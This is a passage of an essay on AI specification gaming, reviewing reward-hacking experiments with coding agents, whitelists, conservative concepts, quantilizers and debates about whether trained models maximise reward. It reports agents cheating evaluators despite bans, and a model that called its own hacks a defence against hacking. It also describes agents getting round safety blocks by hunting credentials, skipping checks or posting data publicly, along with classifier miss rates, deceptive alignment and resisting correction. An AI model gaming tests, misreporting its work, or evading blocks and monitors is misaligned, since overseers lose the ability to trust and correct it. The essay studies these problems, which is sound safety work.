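The rise is partly due to greater ability, because some of the earlier models couldn't get far enough in the more complicated tasks to have a chance to cheat. The later models also mentioned opportunities to cheat more often in their reasoning, but they may only have been writing down thoughts that the earlier models left out.

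A more direct experiment kept the instruction in place during training. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained four open models on hard programming problems with an evaluator they could fool. The prompts ranged from asking for cheating to forbidding it. For all four models, the share of programs that passed this evaluator rose during training, while the share that passed a stricter one stayed close to zero. Forbidding cheating delayed and reduced it but didn't prevent it.

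A calculation shows why a ban might delay cheating without stopping it. Suppose honest attempts at a hard problem always fail, but one attempt in a group of eight breaks the ban and passes. If a pass earns 1 point and a failure 0, the average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. Under the scoring method that magnified the bonus for "indeed", the attempt that broke the ban gets a training signal of about +2.6, and each of the seven that obeyed it gets about −0.4. Because the ban isn't part of the reward, training teaches the model to disregard it.

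The ban still affects how soon this happens. If the model would cheat on one attempt in ten without a ban, about 57% of groups will contain a cheat that training can reinforce. If the ban lowers the rate to one in 1,000, fewer than 1% will.

Hu and colleagues also checked whether one of these models had forgotten what cheating was. When asked, it still identified the forbidden methods as reward hacks, but it described its own use of them as a way to prevent reward hacking. A simple misreading of the word "cheat" does not easily explain this. It is close to what Bensinger described, in which a system knows what its makers intended but that knowledge does not control its behaviour.

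The experiment differed from ordinary use in two ways. Every prompt explained how to cheat, even those that forbade it, and honest success was so rare that cheating was almost the only way to earn a reward. In a second version, the researchers put the same information in documents used to train the models before reinforcement learning, and the prompt didn't mention cheating. All four models still learned to cheat.

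An agent can also pick up cheating from another agent. The group showed other models programs that a cheating teammate had written for different problems, then asked them to write their own. With ten such examples from one teammate, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 84.9% of its programs, Claude Opus 5 in 17.4% and GPT-5.5 in 0.4%. The group hadn't trained these models against the evaluator. They may have misread the examples as a guide to how the team worked, though GPT-5.5 almost entirely avoided this.

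### Shortcuts and floods

The agents in these experiments behaved little like the broom that flooded the workshop. The broom did far more work than anyone wanted, while a coding agent that fakes a result or invents a summary does too little. Effort isn't part of the score in either case, but each extra bucket slightly raised the broom's chance of success, whereas a program that passes all its tests can't score any higher. When a task has a fixed pass mark and an honest solution is hard to find, the easiest way to reach that mark is likely to be a shortcut.

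The experiments also can't show whether telling an agent not to cheat in one way sends it to the nearest unblocked strategy. In each setting, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues banned one form of cheating and measured only that form, so a model that switched to another would have looked honest. Roth and colleagues offered two shortcuts in their single-player tests of prompts, but the explicit ban covered both. To test the claim, researchers would forbid only one shortcut and count how often the models used the other.

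## The safe burrito, a proposal for conservative concepts and whitelists

Forbidding one shortcut leaves the others open because a blacklist allows everything it doesn't mention. A whitelist allows only what it lists, so it rules out options nobody thought of. Suppose an agent has 1,000 possible actions, 900 harmless and 100 harmful. Its designers have examined 200 of them and found 20 harmful ones. If they blacklist those 20, the agent can still take the other 80 harmful actions. If they whitelist the 180 harmless ones they found, the agent can't take any harmful actions, but it also loses the 720 harmless actions that nobody has examined.

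The difference between a blacklist and a whitelist grows as the agent becomes more capable. If it learns 1,000 new actions, the blacklist allows all of them and the whitelist allows none. Britain's 2016 drug law made roughly this switch from a blacklist to a whitelist. But a strict whitelist rules out solutions nobody has examined, and people want capable machines largely because they can find such solutions. One compromise is a conservative concept, a simple rule that covers the approved examples and as little else as possible, so designers don't have to list every permitted case.

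### Four rules for seven numbers

Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* introduces the idea with a guessing game. Someone has a set of numbers in mind and says that 3, 5, 13 and 19 are in it, while 4, 14 and 28 are not. At least four rules fit these answers.

| Rule | Numbers it allows from 1 to 100 | Largest number it allows |
|---|---|---|
| All odd numbers | 50 | No limit |
| Odd numbers from 3 to 19 | 9 | 19 |
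| Primes from 3 to 19 | 7 | 19 |
| Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | 4 | 19 |

A program that learns the simplest rule will learn "all odd numbers". If it then searches for a very large one, it might return 9⁹⁹⁹, which has little in common with the examples except being odd. The same kind of rule produced the tiny smiling faces. The safest rule allows only the four listed numbers, but it is useless for finding a fifth. The two rules in between are conservative concepts.

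The examples don't determine how narrow the rule should be. Suppose we give the four rules complexity scores of 1, 3, 4 and 8, add w points for every number from 1 to 100 that a rule allows, and choose the rule with the lowest total. With w = 0 we get all odd numbers, with 0.1 the odd numbers from 3 to 19, with 1 the primes, and with 2 the bare list. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) admit that it isn't clear what counts as a reasonable conservative concept, or whether the idea picks out a natural category.

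A commenter on the Arbital article thought ordinary machine learning could do this by heavily penalising a classifier for false positives, the cases it wrongly accepts. That would change nothing in the number game, because all four rules classify the seven known numbers correctly, leaving no errors to penalise. Yudkowsky replied that the examples may be ambiguous in ways the designers don't know about, so the machine has to stay very close to what they approved.

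### A sixth burrito

The burrito problem is to get a capable AI to make a burrito that is safe to eat. Its designers show it five burritos and five other objects. The simplest rule that separates them might accept anything burrito-shaped made mostly of carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen, and a burrito full of botulinum toxin fits that description. The designers could add a burrito with botulinum toxin to the bad examples, but the AI might still accept one with ricin, and if they ruled that out too, one with radioactive iodine.

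A conservative rule would be based on the good examples, which happen to contain no poison. For instance, it might allow only ingredients that appear in the five burritos, in amounts no larger than the largest in any of them. This excludes all three poisons without naming them, and still allows a sixth burrito with a new mixture of the old ingredients. It also excludes mushrooms if none of the five had any. But the rule could still permit a poisonous burrito, because bacteria can produce botulinum toxin in badly stored beans. A machine looking for the cheapest permitted burrito might buy those beans.

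The rule must also apply to burritos, not pictures of them, because a poisoned burrito can look the same as a safe one.

Taylor and colleagues describe the same problem with screwdrivers. A machine given scans of 10,000 screwdrivers should make a fairly average one, even though a minuscule one would be cheaper. If its concept is too narrow, it may report that it can't make any screwdrivers, because it can't copy one of the 10,000 to the precision of the scan. They found no existing method that solved this. Choosing the object a classifier is most confident about tends to produce strange edge cases. Another method trains one network to make objects and a second to tell them from the originals, but the second might detect a slightly wrong shade of paint that the first can't correct. Yu and colleagues later implemented a related idea, a "caution" score used to mark down unusual answers.

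### Christiano's objections

Christiano (2016), in *To me, the most natural way...*, suggested instead that the machine consider many possible meanings of "burrito" and make the thing most likely to be a burrito, which needn't be the most burrito-like thing. In the number game, suppose the four rules are equally likely. Three allow 7, two allow 9 and only one allows 9⁹⁹⁹. A machine choosing the new number most likely to be in the set will therefore pick 7, 11 or 17, without any special preference for narrow rules.

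Yudkowsky doubted that this would always work. If the good examples were fresh burritos and the bad ones stale, the most probable burrito might be one with no trace of staleness, far fresher than any of the examples. Or the machine might learn how people classify burritos and make a weird object whose appearance makes them absolutely certain it is a burrito. He accepted that a machine with enough hypotheses, including "a burrito can't be too fresh", might still be conservative.

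Christiano felt "hopeless" about machines generalising from a few examples in the intended way. In a second comment, *It seems critical to distin...* (2016), he preferred to define a burrito as whatever a good judge would accept, given enough time. A machine rewarded by that judge would learn to stick to definite burritos, so designers wouldn't need to work on conservatism separately. They could also use a strong judge. If it checks one burrito in 100 and uses 50 times the resources that went into making that burrito, judging increases total resource use by only 50%.

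Yudkowsky asked what would stop the machine from seizing control of the ratings, or from using a poison the judge's builders didn't know about. Christiano thought the judge probably needed to be only modestly more powerful than the machine. He said the biggest open problem for his approach was finding a strategy that lets the judge win. This matters because a search can find whatever a judge gets wrong, as the experiments with reward models show.

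### Conservative plans and unusual steps

A machine can make an ordinary burrito by unusual means, such as building nanomachines to assemble it. A conservative planner would instead buy the ingredients at a shop and cook them, because that is how people usually make burritos. Similarly, in a computer game, an agent that can fly might carry a box across the room on foot because the human players in its examples walked.

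Arbital doesn't claim that this makes a bad goal safe. An AI told to produce smiles might count only smiles on real, happy people and use only existing methods of making people happy, but those methods include giving them heroin. This still isn't what the designers wanted, though it is closer than a galaxy of molecular faces.

Sometimes the unusual plan is better. If assembling the burrito by nanomachine had the fewest side effects, the AI could flag that step and ask a person to check it, which would keep some of the usefulness lost by restricting the AI to a whitelist.

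Yudkowsky himself worries that the whole design would then depend on conservatism. A strong search will find a loophole in the definition of "conservative" if there is one, and even a narrow concept may contain a few dangerous members, as the cheap beans did. One possible fix is to count an option as unusual if it is the only permitted one with the property the search is looking for. But every planned event is unusual in at least one way, because the AI planned it, so this rule could count everything as unusual.

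People may also approve a flagged step without thinking. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user before it runs a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, the company replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they may have been less careful than usual. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which suggests that people look harder at a few large decisions than at many small ones. However, a lot of those rejections probably have nothing to do with safety.

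### Permission lists for software agents

Developers already use whitelists to control software agents. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a fixed list of read-only tools, such as those for reading and searching files, that the agent may always use. The agent may also edit files inside the project. A second language model, the classifier, checks most other actions before they run, using the user's messages and more than twenty rules about what to block.

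Users can add permissions, and they often add very broad ones. By June 2026, nearly half of active command-line users had written their own rule for shell commands. Many of these rules allowed any program written in Python or a similar language, and such a program can do almost anything. Auto mode ignores the broadest whitelist rules, but it identifies them with a blacklist that Anthropic concedes will "inevitably be incomplete".

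A list of tools can also be too coarse. In an example from *ToolFence* (2026), an agent permitted to use a payment tool could send money to anyone, so the system also controls sensitive details such as the recipient. *aiAuthZ* (2026) refuses any tool that its policy doesn't list. Its default list of permitted web addresses is empty, so even when a user may fetch web pages, the agent can't send data to an outside site until somebody adds an address. *PolicyGuide* (2026) locks each tool that changes records until the agent has met every condition the written policy sets for that tool.

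*ClawGuard* (2026) uses a language model to write these lists. The model reads the user's request and permits only the actions the task needs. If it isn't clear whether the task needs an action, the model is told to queue the action for the user to check. This is close to Arbital's idea of flagging unusual steps, and it has the same weakness, which is that users get tired of checking.

The classifier in Claude Code replaces most of those requests. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the study with paid testers. In a separate test on 52 real cases where Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted, it missed 17%, while wrongly blocking only 0.4% of ordinary actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but misclassified it as something the user had agreed to. These are Anthropic's figures about its own product, and the 17%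 is only about nine cases.

Anthropic's examples also show agents looking for near substitutes in ordinary work. When one agent couldn't log in, it searched configuration files for other credentials. Another failed a safety check and retried with an option that skips it. When an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the same report on a public website. Auto mode tells a blocked agent to find a safer method and not to work around the block. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, it hands control back to the user. This limit helps against nearest unblocked strategies because it doesn't depend on anyone predicting the next one.

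### Learning the rule behind the patches

Stuart Armstrong suggested that an AI should generalize from the prohibitions it is given. In his example, a cleaning robot rushes its work and knocks over a white vase. The designers forbid it to break white vases, so it breaks a blue one, and they add a patch for blue vases, then red ones, and so on. Armstrong wanted the robot to infer from these patches that it shouldn't break vases. Even the first patch requires some generalization, since it has to cover white vases in every room and every kind of light. He hoped that with enough patches, a machine might infer prohibitions on quite different subjects, such as imprisoning small children.

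A cautious machine should interpret its permissions narrowly and its prohibitions broadly, even though both will sometimes make it refuse to do something harmless.

The vase example looks easy because the intended rule, "don't break vases", is simpler than a list of colours. But if the designers issue a patch whenever they see something they dislike, "don't let the designers see it" is also a simple rule that fits every patch, and a robot could obey it by hiding the pieces. Armstrong recognised that the machine might learn only to manipulate people. He later worked on the wider problem of extending a concept to situations unlike the examples, which he discusses in AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022). One illustration there is a hot dog classifier faced with a new combination of sausage and bread.

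Some evidence suggests that fixes can generalise in current systems. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked Claude Code's classifier and gave Anthropic a set of its successful attacks. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, Apollo tested it on a different set that Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those that the old one had caught. But the main change was to give the classifier more information, such as whether a code repository was public, so this is only partly a case of learning a general rule from examples.

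The training experiments gave mixed results. The effect of penalizing edited puzzle files carried over to other programming problems, but in SocioHack, Qwen sometimes just reworded a scheme to fit the latest patch. Qwen could probably have stated what the patches had in common, but its reward didn't depend on respecting it.

### Quantilizers

Under all of these proposals, the system still searches for the highest score within the limits its designers set. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed weakening the search itself. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, her quantilizer starts with a distribution of ordinary actions, such as those a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take each one. It ranks these actions by expected score and picks at random from the top fraction q.

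Write D(a) for the probability of action a in the ordinary distribution and Q(a) for its probability under the quantilizer. If q is 0.01, the quantilizer discards the worst 99% of the distribution and scales up the rest by a factor of 100. No action can become more than 100 times as likely as before, so in general

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q.

If c(a) is the harm that action a does, and c is never negative, then

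Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a)c(a).

Expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times the ordinary level, even if the designers don't know which actions are harmful. Suppose there are a million equally likely plans and one is a disaster. If the disaster has the highest score, a maximiser always chooses it. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 chooses at random among the best 10,000 plans, so its chance of picking the disaster is at most 1 in 10,000. Taylor also proved that no other method with the same cap on each action gets a higher expected score. The KL penalty limits a model's average drift from its starting behaviour, whereas this cap applies to every action separately.

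Unlike a satisficer, a quantilizer will rarely hand its job to a maximiser if doing so is rare among ordinary actions. This protection comes entirely from the distribution of ordinary actions. *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that a quantilizer has no special reason to remain a quantilizer when it modifies itself, or to make any new agent it builds a quantilizer.

### Where the bound fails

The guarantee depends on how good the ordinary distribution is. Taylor and colleagues consider this the main problem, because random ordinary actions have to be safe while the best 1% of them have to be good enough to complete the task. If only one ordinary plan in a billion would cure a disease, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 will almost certainly fail. Lowering q to one in a billion would make it succeed, but the bound would then permit a one-in-a-million harm to happen every time. *Embedded Agency*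 notes that lowering q may seem to improve results until the system fails, possibly without warning.

Repeated choices also weaken the bound. Suppose a disaster takes three unusual steps in a row, and a person takes each with probability one in 100, so the ordinary risk is one in a million. A quantilizer that chooses each step separately with q = 0.01 can make each one 100 times as likely, which makes the disaster certain. It would have to choose whole plans to keep the original guarantee, but ordinary plans become harder to describe as they get longer.

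The calculation also assumes that the score never leaves out anything good. Suppose half of all ordinary actions have a hidden benefit of 10 points and the other half a hidden cost of 10. The average hidden cost is zero, and multiplying it by 100 gives zero, but the quantilizer might choose only from the harmful half and lose 10 points every time. *When to use quantilization* argues that if hidden effects are unlimited in both directions, only imitating ordinary behaviour gives any guarantee. If hidden losses have a limit but hidden gains don't, either imitation or maximising gives a better guarantee than quantilizing.

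*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) tested the idea on three simulated tasks with deliberately faulty scores. A car had to reach a finishing line but earned points for being far to the right, a hopping robot earned points for leaning forward, and a pinball player could trap the ball between two bumpers and score indefinitely. The quantilizers learned by imitating the best-scoring fraction of human recordings. They beat the maximisers on all three tasks because every maximiser exploited its faulty score.

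The quantilizers did less well against a program that imitated all the recordings. Only the hopping robot clearly beat it, and only when copying the top 1%. On the other two tasks the quantilizers did somewhat worse, even though pinball was the one task where the theory's guarantee applied. A shortage of examples may be part of the reason, since the top 1% was about 38 of the 3,835 hopping recordings but fewer than four of the 380 pinball games.

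Researchers have since tried similar random choices with newer models. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) studied robot controllers that propose many movements and carry out the one with the best predicted score. As the number of proposals grew, the controllers more often chose a movement whose predicted score was too high. The paper therefore tested soft best-of-n, the random selection method that Khalaf and colleagues used on language models. This method only adds randomness to the choice among a model's existing proposals. How to train a model to be a quantilizer is still an open problem, according to a reply in a discussion on Forethought's newsletter about making AI systems risk-averse.

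## What the cases share, and whether gradient descent changes the argument

Quantilizers and whitelists are meant for a machine that searches hard for whatever scores highest. Several researchers doubt that gradient descent produces such machines. The ten cases are relevant to this dispute because they differ in what did the searching and in what happened after each patch.

| Case | What did the searching | Rich domain? | What people patched | What came next | Evidence |
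|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiles and heroin | An imagined superintelligence | Yes | Each bad plan in turn | Near substitutes | Imagined |
| Cauldron and off switch | An imagined agent | Yes | The weight the agent may move | The same flood, with the work done by helpers | Imagined, plus small simulations |
| Asimov's laws | Fictional robots | Yes | The duty to prevent harm | A different kind of harm | Imagined; the later benchmarks involve no search |
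| EURISKO | A program and its author | Yes | Repairs and other tactics | Mostly a different extreme | Historical |
| Tax and regulation | Lawyers and bankers; a language model | Yes | Leases and other loopholes | Mostly near substitutes | Historical and measured |
| Doom inside a learned model | An evolutionary search | Yes | No single trick; the researchers added randomness | The tricks stopped paying | Measured |
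| Reward models | Best-of-n and reinforcement learning | Yes | The bonus for length | No less over-optimisation; replacement unknown | Measured |
| Partial monitors | Reinforcement learning | No, three known cheats | The cheat the monitor could see | A cheat it couldn't see | Measured |
| Coding agents | Trained language models | Yes | Cheating, by written instruction | Less cheating; nobody counted substitutes | Measured |
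| Safe burrito | An imagined burrito maker | Yes | One poison at a time | Another poison | Imagined, plus tests of related methods |

In nearly every case, the score omitted or misrepresented something people cared about, and a search found options that scored well for the wrong reason. Those options were not always extreme. EURISKO stopped just short of the limits, and the coding agents took shortcuts.

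The imagined cases can't show how often near substitutes appear, because their outcomes are invented. The clearest real examples of near substitutes are the leasing deals and the partial monitors. In both, the patch left the payoff in place, since the tax saving was still worth having and an edited test still earned full marks. When Congress limited the use of leasing losses and researchers stopped a model from replacing the test, they removed the payoff itself, and those routes stopped working.

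The monitored puzzles also show that a patch can fail in a domain that isn't rich, since there were only two other known cheats for the monitor to miss.

### A design that nobody sensible would build

In his comments on Arbital, Christiano called a maximiser with ad hoc penalties doomed. He also argued that anyone who wants to maximise something they can't define has to build a system that doesn't maximise an explicit definition. He didn't expect other rough stand-ins for what people value to do much better than a list of exceptions. He suggested that researchers who say the problem won't arise may mean that nobody reasonable will build a system that has it.

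Yudkowsky didn't defend the design. He still expected approval-seeking agents to maximise something once somebody worked out their architecture in detail, and he promised to make the article's assumption about maximising clearer.

Later developments give each of them some support. Developers do build systems with ad hoc penalties, such as subtracting points for detected cheating. But they apply those penalties during training, and a finished model doesn't necessarily compare its options by the training score.

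### What reward does to a network

Alex Turner, who helped to devise the attainable utility penalty, makes that last point the centre of his argument. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), an essay on his website TurnTrout, he argues that reward shapes a network without necessarily becoming its goal. A later note limits the essay to policy-gradient methods, which adjust a network's choices directly. In their simplest form, after the network takes action a in situation s, the program changes its parameters by

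η(R − b)∇log π(a|s)

π(a|s) is the probability that the network takes that action, R is the reward, b is the average reward and η sets the size of the step. The reward determines how much more or less likely the action becomes. The formula does not require the network to represent R or use it to compare actions.

Turner's example is a robot whose trainer presses a reward button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Training strengthens whatever the robot was computing at the time, which was probably about the rubbish, not the button. Suppose the robot could earn 100 points by pressing the button itself, but only one by binning rubbish. A maximiser that knew both figures would press the button immediately. But if the robot being trained would press it only once in ten million attempts, it has about a 10% chance of doing so in a million attempts, so training will probably never reinforce pressing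 the button.

Turner argues that selecting for high reward need not produce agents that want reward, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies the reward. If an agent earns a reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training favours "seek reward", "reach the goal" and "go to red things" equally. This ambiguity, which the smiley-face argument also relied on, makes an obsession with reward less likely, but it doesn't ensure that the agent will learn the goal instead of the colour.

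Turner credits the essay partly to conversations with Quintin Pope, another alignment researcher. Pope remarked that an AI might still seek control of the button to stop anyone from changing its values. Even an agent that doesn't pursue reward would then have a reason to resist correction.

In a later essay on TurnTrout, Turner withdraws one of his arguments, which assumed that an agent would form its main goals before it knew what reward was. But language models have read about reward before reinforcement learning begins. If that reading raised the chance of pressing the button to one in 1,000, a million attempts would include about 1,000 presses that training could reinforce.

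Turner now considers direct pursuit of reward more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that ordinary training won't produce it spontaneously. He cites an Anthropic experiment that gradually led Claude towards rewriting its own reward function. Claude did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials, although the function was plainly broken. The result concerns one kind of tampering by an earlier model, so it is weak evidence about more capable models.

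Turner contrasts the pursuit of reward with specification gaming, which Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define as satisfying an objective's literal specification without achieving the intended outcome. Their example is a student who copies homework to get a good mark. In 2025 he classed nearly all the reward hacking seen so far as specification gaming. The distinction is useful, but it limits how reassuring his argument can be. A model that writes the expected answers into its code has failed at the task whether or not it pursues reward. Training only has to favour whatever scores well on a flawed specification for edge instantiation to occur.

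### Caring about work and caring about evaluations

Turner makes a separate argument about agents that plan. In *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs* (2022), also on TurnTrout, he and Garrett Baker imagine a mother who can choose what her child will care about. They compare a child who cares about working hard with one who cares about plans that his mother would evaluate as hard work.

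At first the children behave alike. As the second child becomes more intelligent, he studies his mental model of his mother and notices its faults. She has a crush on the gym teacher, so the model gives slightly better marks to plans that involve the gym. Eventually he finds that writing strange symbols on a blackboard with his head tilted at 63 degrees makes the model return a score of ten million instead of the usual eight or nine. The first child has no reason to look for a plan that involves no work.

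In a follow-up on TurnTrout, Turner argues that we should expect problems like the nearest unblocked strategy from the second child. Most people are more like the first. Somebody who likes sweets doesn't search for the experience that would most strongly trigger the part of the brain that likes sweets. An agent that can think about its own thinking will also avoid plans it expects to fool it, since being fooled would get it less of what it values.

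He accepts that any planner will sometimes choose a plan because it has overestimated that plan's value, but he thinks the errors stay small when the planner considers a few ordinary plans. The earlier calculation with random errors supports him. The best-looking of three equally good options is overestimated by 0.85 standard deviations on average, compared with 3.24 for the best-looking of 1,000.

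This kind of caution protects the values the agent actually has. If a machine has learned to value anything shaped like a smile, a plan to make a trillion tiny faces satisfies its values, and only its designers would call the plan an error. Turner's argument therefore rules out one danger, an agent that searches for flaws in its judge, but still relies on training to teach roughly the right values.

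Turner thinks roughly the right values may be enough. A pupil who cares slightly more about grades and one who cares slightly more about learning will both do well at school. Two people obsessed with diamonds, one preferring pink and the other white, would both make diamonds if they became superintelligent. But he accepts that a superintelligence in full control of the future would kill us if it mainly valued something irrelevant, such as paperclips. These examples don't show how large an error we could survive.

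He also sketches a program for a diamond-seeking planner. It starts with no plan, generates five changes at a time, accepts the first one that raises the predicted number of diamonds, and stops when it can't find another improvement. Its check for self-deception is very important, because the planners in the Wall task also kept improving their plans against a prediction, and the plans got worse.

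### Ordinary faces and the most face-like picture

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) gives a different reason to think learned values could be close enough. Yudkowsky had argued that human value is fragile because leaving out a single component can ruin the result. For example, a future designed without regard to boredom might repeat one perfect moment forever.

Grace replies that human faces are fragile in the same sense, since a face without a nose looks badly wrong, yet image generators hardly ever leave out the nose. She shows eight generated faces that she didn't select for quality, and recalls only one serious failure, a person whose face was neon green goo. An adult writing down human values from memory may forget boredom, just as a child drawing a face from memory may forget the nose, but a network that learns from many examples tends to make smaller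 mistakes.

This is a strong reply to the claim that a learned goal will be missing whole components. But an image generator draws samples, whereas an optimiser looks for the highest score, and the two can give very different results even when the model is perfect. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, 100 tosses will give between 50 and 70 heads in about 97% of trials. The single most probable sequence, however, is 100 heads, which occurs about once in 15 billion trillion trials. A sampler would practically never produce that sequence, but a program that searched for the most probable one would return it every time.

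For faces, the equivalent is to search for the picture that a classifier is most certain shows a face. In 2015, Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune searched for pictures that image classifiers would label with very high confidence. Many of the pictures that the networks classified as familiar objects looked like static or abstract patterns to people. Those networks are old now, but Taylor and colleagues expected the same problem with screwdrivers.

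Best-of-n lies between sampling and a full search. Suppose a generator produces a meaningless pattern once in a million pictures, and a classifier scores that pattern above every real-looking face.

| Pictures to choose from | Chance that the chosen picture is a meaningless pattern |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% |
| 10,000,000 | 99.995% |

The generator is equally good in every row. Grace's evidence is about the first row, where people take what the model produces. The results in the other rows depend on how many pictures somebody compares and how the classifier treats the rare bad pictures.

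Grace herself notes a possible exception, in which training accidentally produces a system that only pretends to have the intended goal until it is free to act. Its real goal could then be very far from the intended one, and good behaviour during training wouldn't reveal the difference.

### How maximisation comes back

Gradient descent may produce a system that mostly acts from habit. Grace describes an extreme version, a machine made of a huge number of rules such as "if the body is in the hallway, move north". It could tidy a house reliably, but we shouldn't expect it to find strange new ways to tidy, because nothing in it searches for them.

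Developers can add search to a network after training it. In a footnote to his 2022 essay, Turner suggests that the key factor is probably how much of a system's computation at runtime comes from search. He expected the theoretical agent AIXI, which considers every possible plan, to pursue reward. Best-of-n, guided search and planning with a world model all add search without changing how the network learned. In experiments with each method, more search sometimes made the true result worse, but often did not.

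Reinforcement learning can also find a flaw during training, when it compares many attempts. The finished model may then cheat on its first attempt at a new task, without any search at that point. When Ward and colleagues penalised one kind of cheating, the model they trained switched to another, although the policy-gradient formula has no step that searches for substitutes.

Long tasks probably add to the danger. If a program scores only the final result, it can reward every step of a successful attempt, including a shortcut taken halfway through. A longer task also has more places where a shortcut might work. The open models trained with reinforcement learning for reasoning cheated more than their earlier versions, although greater ability explains part of the increase.

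Whether a score gets exploited also depends on how people use it. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) considers "helpers", models that train or check a main system. The main system is more likely to exploit a helper if the helper's output is its training signal, or if the main system understands its own situation, and less likely if its goal has little to do with the helper's output. Reward models and penalising monitors supply a training signal, so they are more likely to be exploited than the monitor in GRAFT, which never alters the reward.

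Grace also doubts that companies will want the systems that search hardest. Employers usually prefer people who follow rules predictably to people who advance the company's success in unforeseen ways, and customers may feel the same about machines. She concedes that the market would probably still produce more goal-directed systems than is good for society, because some of the harm falls on outsiders. In the leasing deals, for example, the company, the city and the arrangers all gained at the taxpayer's expense. Some current coding agents already look for workarounds when they are blocked.

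### When a surprising solution is welcome

People often want an AI because it may find solutions they haven't thought of. Nobody can intend a specific solution before imagining it, so any such solution is unintended in one sense. Krakovna and colleagues accordingly describe specification gaming as the flip side of ingenuity.

But a surprising option is a case of edge instantiation only if it is worth little to the designers. They can test this by asking whether they would still want the plan after seeing everything it does. The workshop owner would immediately reject a plan that puts 100 litres of solvent in the river. Lenat was delighted with EURISKO's fleet, but the tournament directors were not, because he and they wanted different things from the game.

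The test is hard to apply when a plan is too long or technical for the designers to follow. They may approve a harmful plan because they don't see the harm, or reject a good one because they don't understand the benefit. A rule against unfamiliar plans prevents the first mistake but makes the second more common. It would have blocked EURISKO's fleet, and it would also block a new treatment for a disease.

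### The worry as Yudkowsky and Soares restated it

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025) starts from trained systems rather than a badly written goal. Joe Carlsmith summarises and criticises the book in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*. The concern is that training leaves an AI with a tangle of strange drives that happened to earn high scores. With so many drives, the book argues, "at least one is likely to be open-ended". A little more matter and energy would always satisfy that drive further, so the AI would never be fully satisfied.

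This version doesn't depend on the AI caring about reward, so Turner's 2022 argument doesn't refute it. It also no longer depends on programmers writing the goal before the machine understands them. The extreme outcome now comes from whatever the AI learned to want, once it has enough power to pursue it fully.

Carlsmith agrees that people shouldn't let an AI with slightly wrong long-term goals optimise the future without limit. But he denies that one open-ended drive determines everything the AI does, because it may also dislike breaking rules or fear the consequences of failure. These motives can outweigh its ambition unless taking over has almost no downside. He also thinks that people who treat current systems' strange behaviour in new situations as evidence should count their good behaviour there too. Image classifiers make mistakes that no human would make, but many are still reliable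 enough to use.

He puts most weight on motives that apply to actions instead of outcomes. Suppose telling one lie today would save an AI from telling five next year. An AI that loses a point for every lie would tell it, but an AI that refuses to lie would not, even though it would tell more lies overall. He wants AIs to treat instructions the way the second AI treats lying, following them now even if that leads to being switched off and following none later.

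Carlsmith acknowledges that this still leaves the problem of the nearest unblocked strategy. An AI that refuses to lie but strongly wants some long-term result may find a harmful plan that involves no lies. He points out that the worry would apply even to an AI with scruples exactly like a human's, if it had enough ways to take power.

The number of routes to power matters a great deal. Suppose an AI's scruples have a 99% chance of ruling out each route, independently of the others. If there are three routes, they rule out all of them with 97% probability. If there are 1,000, that falls to about 0.004%. Real scruples aren't independent, since a general reluctance to disobey could cover every route or fail on all of them together. But the calculation shows why Carlsmith also wants to restrict what an AI can do. If outside restrictions closed 990 of the 1,000 routes, the AI's scruples would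 rule out the remaining 10 with about 90% probability.

### What each side would build

Turner wants designers to stop looking for an objective that is safe to maximise and instead study what training builds inside the network. To make an AI that produces diamonds, he would start by rewarding a pretrained model when it collects diamonds. He admits that this plan has open questions. The largest is whether the model will learn the concept its trainers had in mind, which is also the question left by the tiny smiling faces.

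He rejects Christiano's approach of training an agent to seek approval. In *Don't align agents to evaluations of plans* (2022), on TurnTrout, he says he is about 95% confident that nobody will train a judge that can withstand an agent as intelligent as itself, and about 90% confident even if the judge is somewhat more intelligent. Christiano had hoped that a modestly stronger judge would be enough. They disagree less about agents with few options. When an agent chooses among ten buttons, the judge has only ten cases to get right, but an agent that writes 250 words from a vocabulary of 10,000 can produce 10¹⁰⁰⁰ sequences. Most are nonsense, but the judge must not give a high mark to any that are harmful.

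Turner and Baker are also sceptical about limiting the search. They share the worry that a satisficer might build a dangerous machine, and they doubt that a quantilizer would work if it started from all possible plans. Taylor's quantilizer avoids the worst of that objection because it starts from ordinary human actions.

Arbital recommends conservative whitelists. Turner agrees that an exact list of approved plans leaves an optimiser nothing to exploit, but he thinks this protection disappears when people ask for a good result they couldn't have achieved themselves. Nobody has shown how far a conservative concept could extend the protection.

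Carlsmith aims for an AI that follows instructions safely and accepts correction, with outside limits on its options. He would use early systems like this to help make later ones safe. He thinks it is extremely dangerous to rely on the restraint of AIs that are smarter than we are and have strange drives, and he wants any period of doing so to be short. Carlsmith says that Yudkowsky and Soares agree that a correctable AI is a better near-term goal than one with perfect values, but that they expect attempts to build it to fail as well.
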